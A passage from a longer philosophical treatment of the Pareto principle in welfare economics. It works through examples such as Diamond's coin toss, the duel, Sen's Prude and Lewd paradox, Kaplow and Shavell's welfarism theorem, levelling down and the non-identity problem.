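Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether the social ranking should follow expected utility at all. Suppose Ana and Ben equally need a medicine and there is only one dose, which can't be split. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The official in charge can give the dose to Ana or toss a fair coin. With equal weights, both possible outcomes have a total of 1, so the coin toss has an expected total of

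½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1,

exactly the same as giving the dose straight to Ana. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

Changing the weights doesn't help, because the expected value of the toss is an average of the values of its two outcomes, and an average can't be higher than both. So if Diamond is right, the social ranking has to violate independence. Broome notes that some philosophers have accepted this and built theories in which society considers how good each person's prospects are.

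The usual reply is that we have described the outcomes too crudely. "Ben goes without after losing a fair toss" is a different social state from "Ben goes without because the official favoured Ana". Suppose Ben and Ana each think losing fairly is slightly less bad than losing to favouritism, and give it a utility of 0.1. The toss then has an expected total of 1.1 and ranks higher, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

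Redescribing the outcomes this way fits the definition of a social state as a complete description, but it has two problems. First, by Pareto indifference, fairness can add to the social value of a state only if it matters to somebody's preferences. If Ana and Ben care only about the medicine, the toss doesn't add the extra 0.1, and someone who still thinks the toss is better disagrees with Harsanyi about more than how to describe the outcomes. The second, technical problem is that the theory requires society to rank every lottery over the redescribed outcomes, including one in which "Ana gets the dose by winning a fair toss" is certain to happen. No official could carry out that lottery, because a toss that Ana is certain to win isn't fair.

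### Equal prospects and unequal outcomes

Diamond's coin concerns people's chances. Someone who cares about how equal people end up will object to a different premise, ex ante Pareto indifference. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem used this premise to treat joint luck and split luck as equally good, because each person's prospects are the same in both. But if a and s both equal 1, joint luck always leaves Ana and Ben equal, while split luck always leaves one of them ahead. Anyone who prefers joint luck for this reason has to reject the premise.

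The conflict can also involve strict preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben can either have 4 units of utility each or toss a coin to decide who gets 10 and who gets nothing. They both prefer the toss, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. An observer who adds up the square roots of their utilities after the toss gets about 3.2 whichever way the coin lands, compared with 4 for the safe option. She therefore prefers the safe option, although Ana and Ben both prefer the toss.

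This observer can still accept the ex post principle, because neither outcome of the toss is Pareto-superior to 4 each. Her best argument is that she would choose the safe option if she knew how the coin would land, whichever way that was, so not knowing shouldn't change her mind. Greaves cites an objection to ex ante Pareto by Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who advise us to decide as we would with full information. A defender of the ex ante principle can answer that Ana and Ben also know that one of them will end up with nothing, and both still want to take the chance. I find this answer fairly strong when they understand the odds and agree about them, but much weaker otherwise.

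### The duel

Harsanyi assumed that everybody accepts the same probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory instead gives each person her own probabilities as well as her own utilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) use the example of a duel to show what the Pareto principle implies when people's probabilities differ.

Two men have agreed to fight to the death, but either can still back out. Let each have a utility of 1 if he wins, −2 if he loses and 0 if there is no duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

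0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.55

from fighting. Both prefer the duel, and the ex ante Pareto principle ranks it above no duel. But one man will win and the other will die, so if their utilities are on a common scale, the total is −1 whatever happens. (Gilboa and colleagues set the loss at −5. Each man then expects 0.10, and the total is always −4.)

The men can't both be right about their chances. Each needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning to want the duel, and two such chances add up to more than 1. If they agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them would rather stay at home. The ex post principle doesn't rank the duel against no duel, because the winner would prefer having fought and the loser wouldn't.

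People sometimes agree about which option they prefer but have conflicting reasons for it. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. In his main example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure the old ways and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

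He argues that a preference alone doesn't justify anything, so an observer who defers to people's preferences must be relying on the reasons behind them. When those reasons contradict each other, the observer can't rely on them without first deciding who is right. This doesn't mean the bridge would be bad. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues don't argue that the duel shouldn't take place, only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify it.

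Mongin shows that these cases are common in Savage's theory. Whenever two rational people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

### Why beliefs and tastes can't both be combined

Spurious unanimity also undermines Harsanyi's theorem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1979 that a group that combines its members' beliefs separately from their values can't both respect the Pareto principle and avoid giving one member dictatorial power. Mongin proved a similar result for Savage's theory in 1995.

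Ana wants the office walls painted green and thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. Ben wants them blue and thinks the chance of rain is 20%. Both prefer a plan to paint the walls green if it rains and blue if it doesn't over the opposite plan, because each thinks they will probably get the colour they like.

Suppose society has its own probability of rain, q, and ranks outcomes by a weighted sum, with positive weights for both people. (It can get the sum from Harsanyi's theorem, applied to coin tosses, whose odds nobody disputes.) The proposed plan has a higher expected social utility than the opposite one by

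(2q − 1) × [W(green) − W(blue)].

The Pareto principle requires this to be positive. So society must either think rain is more likely than not and prefer green, or think rain is less likely than not and prefer blue. Either way, it agrees with the same person about the weather and the paint.

Suppose society sides with Ana on the paint. Now the colleagues choose a carpet. Ana slightly prefers wool, while Ben so strongly prefers cork that society's weighted sum favours cork. Both prefer "wool if it rains, cork if it doesn't" to the opposite plan, for the same reasons as before. Because society prefers cork, it must now think rain is less likely than not, which contradicts what it had to think when choosing the paint.

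Society can avoid the contradiction only if Ben's tastes never outweigh Ana's, however strong his are, which means giving his tastes no weight. The weak Pareto principle permits this, making Ana a dictator, but the strong principle rules it out, so no social ranking is possible. Mongin's theorem follows this general pattern but also covers societies that adopt one person's beliefs instead of one person's tastes.

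We have to give up either expected utility for the social ranking or the Pareto principle. According to Mongin, most writers would give up the Pareto principle, because they think a society's preferences should meet the same standard of rationality as its members'. Someone could reject that view and let society be less coherent than its members. The case against spurious unanimity doesn't depend on whether society must meet that standard, so it is a more direct reason to restrict the Pareto principle.

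### Restricting the ex ante principle

Gilboa and colleagues propose applying Pareto indifference only to options for which everybody agrees on the probability of each outcome. This includes coin tosses but not the duel. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted combination of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of people's probabilities.

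The part about probabilities is surprising, since the condition applies only where people's beliefs agree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between betting on it and betting against it, so society must be too, which means society also puts the probability at 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to events about which people disagree.

If society gives the two duellists' beliefs equal weight, it assigns each a 50% chance of winning. Each man's expected utility is then −0.5, and society prefers no duel. But society doesn't always reject a project when people's beliefs differ. Suppose Ana thinks a new café has a 60% chance of success and Ben thinks 90%, and opening it raises both people's expected utility if the chance is above 50%. With positive weights for both people's beliefs and utilities, society's estimate falls between theirs,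 so it also prefers opening the café.

Averaging people's probabilities works badly when they have different evidence. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back, and each is then asked how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, which would make the total odd, so each says 10%. Any average of their answers is also 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out from their answers that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

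Restricting the Pareto principle to cases where people agree about probabilities isn't enough, because even that agreement can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same criticism of the condition proposed by Gilboa and colleagues, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everybody would abandon if they shared what they knew. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool their information. Other recent proposals weaken the principle further, so that it still leads to a weighted sum of utilities but lets society form its beliefs from the evidence.

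In the urn example, Ana and Ben could solve the problem by telling each other their answers, since each would then realise that the other had drawn white. The duellists, however, already know how confident they both are. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities and then learn different things, they can't still disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge. So if the men's confidence is common knowledge, different evidence can't fully explain it. Either they started from different probabilities or at least one of them has reasoned badly.

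A further proposal accepts a unanimous preference only if everybody would be better off in expectation under some single set of probabilities. The café passes this test and the duel fails it. The bridge may pass, because even the people who want the old ways gone might be glad to have it if everybody expected it to bring only a little convenience. Mongin would still object that convenience isn't why these people want the bridge.

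## Mistaken preferences, rights and equality

In the duel and the bridge examples, people agreed on what to do only because their beliefs conflicted. A unanimous preference can also be a poor guide when nobody's beliefs conflict. In the late 1920s, the American industrialist Eben Byers drank about 1,400 bottles of Radithor, a tonic that contained radium. The radium destroyed his jaw and killed him in 1932. The strong Pareto principle still implies that each sale made things better, because Byers preferred the bottles to his money, the manufacturer preferred the money, and we can assume that nobody else minded.

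A defender of the principle can point out that a social state is a complete description. Byers thought he was choosing a state in which the tonic kept him healthy, but he got one in which it poisoned him. He would have ranked that state below keeping his money, so it was never Pareto-superior. This saves the principle as a claim about complete descriptions, but nobody has a complete description before choosing. Anyone who applies the principle to a real sale therefore can't rely on what the buyer asks for and has to find out what the sale will do to him.

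### Adapted and changing preferences

Some preferences would remain even if every factual mistake behind them were corrected. Vita (2000), in *Individual preferences and social justice*, gives the example of a boy in north-east Brazil who can't attend school because he has to work. The government might be able to either raise his pay or find him a place at a school. If he and his parents prefer the pay and nobody else minds, the state with higher pay is Pareto-superior. Vita objects that people can hardly come to want something they can't realistically expect to have. He would ask what has to change in the boy's life before education matters to the family.

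The philosopher Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive. In a chapter of the collection that Sen and Williams edited, he compares them to the attitude of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster worries about adjustments that people make without noticing, but he doesn't object when they deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. He tentatively suggests a way to detect the unnoticed kind. When someone's options shrink, she may stop caring about differences between things she can no longer have, but she shouldn't reverse a strict preference. For example, a free civilian might think it better to be a prisoner in a camp than a guard there. If he enters the camp and then wants to be a guard more than anything, even freedom, his situation has probably distorted his preferences.

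This test needs a ranking from before the options shrank, and a child who has never had the chance to go to school doesn't have one. We could still observe what families choose when their options grow. If most families like this child's choose school once they can afford it, their earlier preference was probably a response to poverty. Even so, that preference may not have been distorted, because a family that needs the money may be choosing well among bad options.

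A choice can also change the preferences by which we judge it. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines Paul, an artist choosing between art school and business school. Art school would lead to life as a struggling artist, while business school would make him a successful banker with a banker's tastes and no interest in art. On a scale from 0 for the life he likes least to 1 for the one he likes most, Paul now gives the artist's life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. As a banker, he would give the banker's life 1. If the choice affects nobody else, art school is Pareto-superior by his current preferences, and business school by those he would have as a banker.

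A series of improvements can even ruin someone whose preferences change. Elster takes this idea from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. Suppose a collector always tires of whatever he has most of. With 8 books and 2 records, he gladly gives a dealer 5 books for 2 records. He then has 3 books and 4 records, tires of records, and gives the dealer 3 of them for 2 books. Each exchange was a Pareto improvement by the two men's preferences at the time, but the collector ends up with 5 books and 1 record, fewer of both than he started with. The Pareto relation is transitive only while each person's preferences stay the same.

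We could require that a person's old and new preferences both favour a change, as if they belonged to two people. That would block the collector's first exchange, because once he tires of records he wishes he had his books back. It would also leave Paul's two schools unranked, along with any schooling that a child resists and later values.

Elster imagines that people in pre-industrial Britain were content, and that industrialization then created new wants faster than it satisfied them. People might have been less satisfied than before and still have preferred their new life. Elster thinks such a change can be for the better, because people who no longer limit their wants to what they can get are more autonomous. Someone who ranks states only by preference satisfaction can't count this gain in autonomy as a reason to prefer the change.

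### Counting only some preferences

Harsanyi, in his chapter of the same collection, also excludes some preferences. He distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He counts only true preferences, and of those he leaves out any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

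Richard Arneson proposed a similar standard in 1990. As Voorhoeve explains, it equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the self-regarding preferences she would have after ideal deliberation, conducted calmly and with full information. Arneson thinks this standard keeps the state neutral between different views of a good life. He calls it "an empty basket", which each person fills with her own considered values.

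Both proposals easily handle the case of Byers, who didn't want to swallow poison. They help less with the other two cases. The boy may know exactly what a school offers and still want the money because his family is so poor. Paul may be calm and fully informed both before and after business school. Voorhoeve concludes that any measure of preference satisfaction has problems with such cases, and suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. That would help the boy, but it gives up the idea that preferences alone determine what is better.

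Vita fears that appealing to "true" preferences allows the paternalism that Harsanyi wanted to prevent. A policymaker could pick the outcome she favours and then claim that it satisfies people's true preferences. Harsanyi's safeguard was to correct a person's preferences only if that person would approve of the correction once he learned of his mistake. This works well for Byers, because a doctor could have shown him the evidence and asked. It works less well when the dispute is about someone's state of mind. If a woman leaves a well-paid job to join a convent, one official may see a considered choice and another a burst of emotion, and more facts about convents won't settle which official is right.

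Leaving out antisocial preferences takes even more judgement. Suppose Ben resents Ana's having all 100 loaves. An evaluator who calls this envy will ignore it, while one who calls it a sense of injustice may count it, so the decision depends on whether the evaluator thinks Ana's share is fair.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would ignore all external preferences, meaning those about what other people get or do, because counting them makes a person's prospects depend on how much others like or respect her. But this excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones. The legal scholar Howard Chang, in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, considers an ascetic who lives simply so that others can have more. A planner who ignored her reason would see a benefit in pushing her to consume more. Chang would therefore count people's moral convictions about their own lives and set aside only their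 wishes about how others should live.

Prejudice can affect a Pareto ranking more easily than a utilitarian one. Prejudiced people can sway a utilitarian total only if there are enough of them or they feel strongly enough. Under the Pareto rule, a single resident who hates the idea of a minority family moving in next door is enough to leave the move unranked, even if everyone else would gain. If we ignore the prejudice, the move is Pareto-superior. Few people would object to ignoring it, but doing so requires a moral judgement that the Pareto rule doesn't supply.

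### Sen's liberal paradox

Meddlesome preferences cause a different problem when people have rights. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) imagined two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. They rank the three possible states as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
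| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more.

Now give each of them authority over their own reading. If two states differ only in whether Prude reads the book, society ranks them as Prude does, and the same goes for Lewd. Together with the weak Pareto principle, this gives three rankings:

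- Nobody reading is better than Prude reading, because the difference concerns only Prude's reading and Prude prefers not to.
- Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, because the difference concerns only Lewd's reading and Lewd prefers to read.
- Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, because both of them prefer it.

So whichever state we choose, another is better: Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, and nobody reading is better than Prude reading.

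The problem isn't peculiar to books. Sen proved that no method can avoid such cycles if it accepts all possible preferences, satisfies the weak Pareto principle, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of states each. The pair can be trivial, such as whether a person sleeps on her back or her belly. Say that Ana decides between w and x, and Ben between y and z, and that they have these rankings, from best to worst:

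- Ana: z, w, x, y
- Ben: x, y, z, w

Society ranks w above x on Ana's authority and y above z on Ben's. Both prefer z to w and x to y. Society therefore ranks z above w, w above x, x above y, and y above z, which is a cycle. (Three states are enough if the two pairs share one, as in the case of the book.) This theorem requires only that the social ranking contain no cycles, while Arrow's theorem assumes independence and full transitivity.

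Other ideas of freedom face similar problems. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* derives a version of the paradox for the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that we can't easily avoid it by limiting which preferences people may have. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can also arise when people are allowed to describe the same events in different ways, an approach some theorists hoped would soften it.

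### Trading rights and ignoring meddlers

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people should be able to give up their rights when it suits them. Prude could promise to read the book in return for Lewd's promise to leave it alone. Both prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it, and once Lewd has waived the right to read, society no longer has to rank Lewd reading above nobody reading, which removes the cycle. Chang adopts this solution, and cites Brian Barry's view that liberalism protects people's choices against unwanted interference but doesn't stop them from trading.

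The trade is hard to carry out. Ben Fine noticed in 1975 that Prude and Lewd are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, because Prude would rather leave the book closed and Lewd would rather open it. *Crooked Timber's Lewd and Prude (2009)* points out that the state would have to enforce the contract, so Lewd could face a penalty and ultimately prison for picking up the book a week later.

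Chang answers that such obstacles affect whether the trade is feasible, not whether it would be good if it took place. That distinction is fair, but it leaves out the difference between a state in which officials check what Lewd reads and one in which Prude simply reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Even if both prefer the state without checks to Lewd reading the book, they may not prefer the state with checks.

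Sen also doubted that the two would want to trade. Each might dislike what the other reads and still think it none of their business. Chang replies that in that case they don't both prefer Prude reading, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Sen could resist this by treating a preference as a desire or a source of happiness that a person may decide not to act on. If a preference instead takes into account everything the person cares about, Chang is right. The conflict is then prevented if even one committed liberal in the society prefers that people read what they like. But this is a fragile basis for rights, because it protects Lewd's reading only as long as somebody has that preference.

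Another solution is to count only what each person wants for themselves. Prude then wants not to read the book, Lewd wants to read it, and neither minds what the other does. Lewd reading it is then Pareto-superior to both alternatives, so there is no cycle. Sen and Williams support the underlying idea that even if someone cares more about what another person reads than about their own reading, the stronger desire isn't necessarily more important morally. But this solution overrules two adults who both want something else, even though no third person objects. For this reason, Chang would ignore external preferences only when people's interests conflict.

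Sen himself concluded that the Pareto principle has exceptions. The two rights make Lewd reading better than nobody reading, and nobody reading better than Prude reading. If the social ranking is transitive, he cannot leave Lewd reading and Prude reading unranked, because Lewd reading must be better, although Prude and Lewd both prefer Prude reading. Sen thinks that we can accept this when a unanimous preference comes from meddling. We then need a way to tell meddling from legitimate concern, and filtering requires the same judgement.

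Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and that a social ranking can guide only the choices that remain. On this view, Lewd's right permits Lewd to open the book but doesn't imply that the world is better when Lewd does. We can then say that Prude reading the book would be better than Lewd reading it, and that nobody may force either of them to bring this about.

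This seems the most convincing reply for anyone who uses the Pareto principle to rank states, because it removes two of the three rankings in the cycle. Its drawback is that people who exercise their rights can end up in a Pareto-inferior state. The reply will not satisfy someone who thinks that violating a right makes the state itself worse, but that view faces a more general objection.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

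Welfarism is the view that how good a state is depends only on people's utilities. A welfarist can take into account how utility is distributed, but nothing else, such as whether someone kept a promise. Kaplow and Shavell argue in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) that everyone who accepts even the weak Pareto principle has to be a welfarist.

Chang retells an example of Sen's that compares two states. In state y, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor man. In state z, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, and the poor man enjoys doing so. Each man has the same utility in both states. Welfarists, and anyone else who accepts Pareto indifference, must therefore call the two states equally good, though many people would say that z is worse.

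Suppose that a method of ranking states agrees with them. The proof that it violates the weak Pareto principle goes as follows.

1. The method ranks y above z, although each person has the same utility in both.
2. Take some good that everybody wants more of, such as bread, and give each person a little more of it in z. Call the result z+.
3. Everybody prefers z+ to z. Since they are indifferent between z and y, they also prefer z+ to y.
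4. The method's score for a state changes continuously with the amount of bread, so a tiny amount can change it only slightly. If the extra bread is little enough, z+ still scores lower than y.
5. The method therefore ranks y above z+, although everybody prefers z+.

Suppose, for example, that the rich man's utility is 8 and the poor man's is 7 in both y and z, on a common scale, and that the method adds up utilities and subtracts 2 for torture. Then y scores 15 and z scores 13. If the bread adds d to each man's utility, z+ scores 13 + 2d. For any positive d below 1, this is less than 15, so the method ranks y above z+ even though both men prefer z+. A smaller penalty for torture would narrow the range of d that produces violations but not eliminate it.

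The previous section used a similar argument, in which a tiny chance of a better desk outweighed the oak trees. The proof here uses a tiny amount of bread instead of a tiny chance, so it needs no lotteries. In a reply to critics under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) stress that the score has to be continuous in only one good.

Kaplow and Shavell use the theorem to argue against notions of fairness in law, such as the idea that a wrongdoer deserves punishment even when it deters nobody. They say that anyone who gives such an idea independent weight must sometimes favour a rule that makes everyone worse off, including the people whom fairness is meant to protect. They do count people's taste for fairness, as they would any other taste.

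Someone who is certain that the torture makes z worse can reverse the argument and conclude that the Pareto principle has exceptions. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem shows that we can't keep both that judgment and the principle, but it doesn't show which to give up. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, likewise argues that the theorem gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

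### Chang's and Hockett's replies

Chang thinks we can keep both the Pareto principle and principles of fairness if the Pareto principle always takes priority. Principles of fairness settle whose interests should give way when interests conflict, and there is no conflict when everybody prefers the same state. If the rich man really would rather endure the torture and have the bread than pay the tax, he can waive his right not to be tortured, and nobody has treated him unfairly.

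Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that fairness could matter in one comparison but not in another that is almost identical. Suppose everyone is better off under legal regime Y than under Z, but one person gains only a penny. Regime X is the same as Y, except that this person ends up a penny worse off than under Z. Fairness would then be irrelevant to the choice between Y and Z but could decide the choice between X and Z, even though X and Y differ by only two pennies. Chang replies that X may be unfair to the person who loses, while Y can't be. This seems enough to meet the objection, since the Pareto rule also treats the two comparisons differently, ranking Y above Z but leaving X and Z unranked.

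However, giving the Pareto principle priority one pair at a time can create a cycle. Suppose a third state, c, has no torture and utilities of 4 for the rich man and 10.5 for the poor man. If bread is worth half a unit to each man, the scores are 15 for y, 14.5 for c and 14 for z+. The Pareto rule doesn't rank c against y or z+, so we compare their scores, and y is better than c, which is better than z+. But z+ is better than y, because both men prefer it.

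One repair is to give each state the highest score among itself and the available states to which it is Pareto-superior, and to break ties by total utility. State z+ then gets y's score of 15 and wins the tie, so the order is z+, y, c. This ranking is complete, contains no cycles and never violates the strong Pareto principle, yet it still gives weight to torture. But if y becomes unavailable, z+ falls back to 14 and drops below c, so the ranking of two states can depend on whether a third is available. Chang accepts that his proposals violate some conditions that theorists usually impose, but argues that these conditions are too strict. That position is reasonable, but it means that fairness and the Pareto principle can be reconciled only by dropping some of these conditions.

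Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, also argues against welfarism. He distinguishes preferences for things such as goods and services from principles about whose preferences should count and for how much. Anyone who recommends a policy relies on such principles, and Hockett argues that this commits her to thinking the world better when people act on them. She can't be indifferent between two states merely because each person's preferences are satisfied equally well in both, so she must reject Pareto indifference. She may also have to violate the other Pareto principles, because she has to overrule preferences that conflict with her principles.

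Hockett is right that no recommendation follows from preferences alone, as we saw with the Pareto rule in the first section, but his further step is less convincing. An official who ranks states by total utility may follow that ranking only because it leads to satisfied preferences. If a coin toss had produced the same satisfaction, she needn't think the world was worse because nobody followed her principle. The argument works against people who value being guided by a principle for its own sake, but a welfarist need not value that.

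### Levelling down

Equality can conflict with the Pareto principle even within welfarism, because a ranking based only on people's utilities can still take account of inequality. Suppose Ana's utility is 10 and Ben's is 4, and an accident lowers Ana's to 4. The inequality is gone, but the second state is worse by the strong Pareto principle, because Ana has lost and Ben has gained nothing. If equality is good in itself, the accident must have made things better in one respect, which critics find absurd. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture.

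In *Inequality* (1993), Larry Temkin says that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everybody is, because it is less equal. He accepts this conclusion, which critics of egalitarianism find absurd, but he doesn't infer that we should blind the sighted, since equality isn't all that matters. Universal blindness can be better in one respect, although it is better for nobody, and still be much worse overall.

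A formula makes the difference clear. Let the value of a state with two people be their total utility minus c times the gap between them, where c is a positive number that measures how much inequality matters. This is the same as

(1 − c) × the higher utility + (1 + c) × the lower utility.

If c is one half, the state before the accident has a value of 14 − 3 = 11, and the state after it has a value of 8. Closing the gap counts in favour of the second state, but the first is still better. The same holds whenever c is below 1, because raising either person's utility then raises the value of the state. Such a view treats equality as valuable in itself and never violates the strong Pareto principle. If c is 2, the values are 2 and 8, so the accident counts as an improvement overall, which the Pareto principle rules out.

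To refute the milder view, critics need the stronger premise that a state can't be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Temkin calls this the Slogan. The Pareto principle doesn't imply it, because the principle concerns only which state is better overall. Those who accept the Slogan can still favour the worse off, for instance by adding up square roots as in the first section, and on that view the accident isn't an improvement in any respect.

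Temkin's main argument against the Slogan concerns desert. If cruel people flourish while saints suffer, making the cruel worse off without helping the saints would be better for nobody, yet many of us think it would reduce injustice. This is a strong example for anyone who believes in desert, though a defender of the Slogan can deny that the cruel people's loss does any good unless it deters them or comforts someone.

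Desert is harder to combine with the Pareto principle than equality is, because of Kaplow and Shavell's theorem. Whether Ana or Ben deserves to be better off isn't a fact about their utilities. A ranking that gives desert any weight and changes continuously with the amount of bread will therefore violate the weak Pareto principle in some cases. A ranking that gives weight to equality can avoid this by keeping c below 1.

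So far the example has assumed that Ben doesn't care what happens to Ana. If he would rather they were equal, even at her expense, he prefers the state after the accident, and the Pareto rule doesn't rank the two states. Harsanyi would ignore Ben's preference if it came from envy, and the state after the accident would again be Pareto-inferior. If Ben sincerely believes in equality, the ranking depends on whether we count people's moral convictions about what others should have. Kaplow and Shavell count them, but Dworkin doesn't.

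## Worlds with different or infinitely many people

The Pareto rule compares how each person fares in one state with how they fare in another, so it applies only when the same people exist in both. Swapping desks and dividing bread meet this condition, but many larger choices don't because they affect who will be born.

Derek Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) introduces it with two imagined women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she has a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at 40 instead of living to 80. Refusing the treatment would be worse for the child, so the rule applies as usual. Clare isn't pregnant yet. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to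 80. Most people think that Clare should wait. But conceiving now isn't worse for the first child, who would have a life well worth living and would otherwise never exist. It isn't worse for the second child either, because that child would never exist.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose a society chooses a cheap energy policy that speeds up global warming, and floods and heat waves kill many people centuries later. The policy also changes the details of people's lives, including when they conceive children. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under a cleaner policy, including the people killed by the floods and heat waves.

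The Pareto rule merely fails to rank the outcomes here. A stronger claim, which Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle, is that an outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. On this principle, the cheap policy doesn't make things worse. Parfit rejects the principle and thinks it makes no moral difference that the victims would otherwise not have existed. Some philosophers think it makes some difference, so we have real but weaker reasons to avoid the policy. David Boonin denies that such choices are wrong, but he agrees that they can make things much worse. The Narrow Telic Principle, as a claim about which states are better, therefore has less support than the debate about right and wrong might suggest.

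### Ignoring people who are missing from one state

One possible repair is to apply the rule only to people who exist in both states. In the energy example, this favours the cheap policy, because people alive now save money and the later victims are left out of the comparison. It also ranks a world in which Ana lives alone with a utility of 101 above one in which she and a million others each have 100.

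The repaired rule is inconsistent. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2025) retells an example from Larry Temkin in which a dash means the person doesn't exist.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 2 | 1 | – |
| F | 1 | – | 2 |
| G | – | 2 | 1 |

Only Ana exists in both E and F, and she does better in E. Only Carla exists in both F and G, and she does better in F. Only Ben exists in both G and E, and he does better in G. So E is better than F, F is better than G, and G is better than E.

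Sakamoto also tries a much more cautious rule, to meet the objection that one person shouldn't settle a comparison involving three. It ranks one state above another only if all but one of the possible people do better in it and the remaining person doesn't do worse, perhaps because she exists in only one of the states. With three people, this rule still produces a cycle.

| State | Ana | Ben | Carla |
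| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each state is better than the next for the two people who exist in both. But state 6 is also better than state 1 for Ben and Carla. A similar series exists for any larger number of people, so requiring near-unanimity in a bigger population doesn't help.

Another idea is to count only the interests of people who actually exist, now or later. Our choices affect who those people are, so the same choice can look right if we make it and wrong if we don't. *The Need for Merely Possible People* (2024) adds a case in which a utilitarian who follows this idea must choose what is worse for everyone whose interests count.

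### Kitcher's version without identities

We can avoid the cycles by ignoring who has which life, as Kitcher's same-number principle, introduced in the first section, does. Under this principle, if the number of people stays fixed, raising some group's quality of life without lowering any other group's makes a world better.

The principle uses a scale for the quality of whole lives instead of existing people's preferences. Kitcher puts 0 at the point where a life becomes worth living and 100 at the best lives we know of. A life's score does not depend on what the person wants at any given moment.

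Suppose Clare can have a child now, whose life would have quality 50, or wait and have a different child, whose life would have quality 80, and that nobody else is affected. The same-number principle ranks waiting higher because the child who would then exist has a better life. The preference version can't rank waiting higher, because neither child exists in both states.

This approach has to assume that the quality of different people's lives is fully comparable, an assumption mentioned in the first section. Kitcher thinks this is easier to defend here than elsewhere, because we are judging possible lives by features we consider crucial to our own, rather than measuring one actual person's wants against another's. That defense seems fair for a life that disease cuts in half, but it is less convincing for the calm life and the brilliant, anxious one that Ana and Ben disagreed about in the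 fourth section.

Parfit once defended a similar principle for worlds with equal numbers of people, but later thought his appeal to impersonal principles was a bad mistake. Many people think morality's concern with well-being should be explained by what is good or bad for people. Parfit came to prefer a wider person-affecting view, on which giving someone a good life can benefit them even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. On that view, Clare should wait because she would benefit the second child more than she could benefit the first.

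### When the numbers differ

The same-number principle doesn't apply if one world has more people than another. Kitcher looked for a formula that would cover these cases too, and concluded that none could meet four requirements that he found plausible. Take a world with a large number of people, say ten billion, who all have lives of quality 100. Let one point be a trivial difference, such as occasional indigestion. The requirements are roughly these:

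- No number of lives at quality 1, which are barely worth living, is better than the ten billion best lives.
- Enough lives at quality 99 are better than the ten billion best lives.
- If enough lives at some quality are better than the ten billion best lives, then some number of lives one point lower would make a world that is better than an empty one.
- If some number of lives at a given quality would make a world better than an empty one, then enough of them are better than the ten billion best lives.

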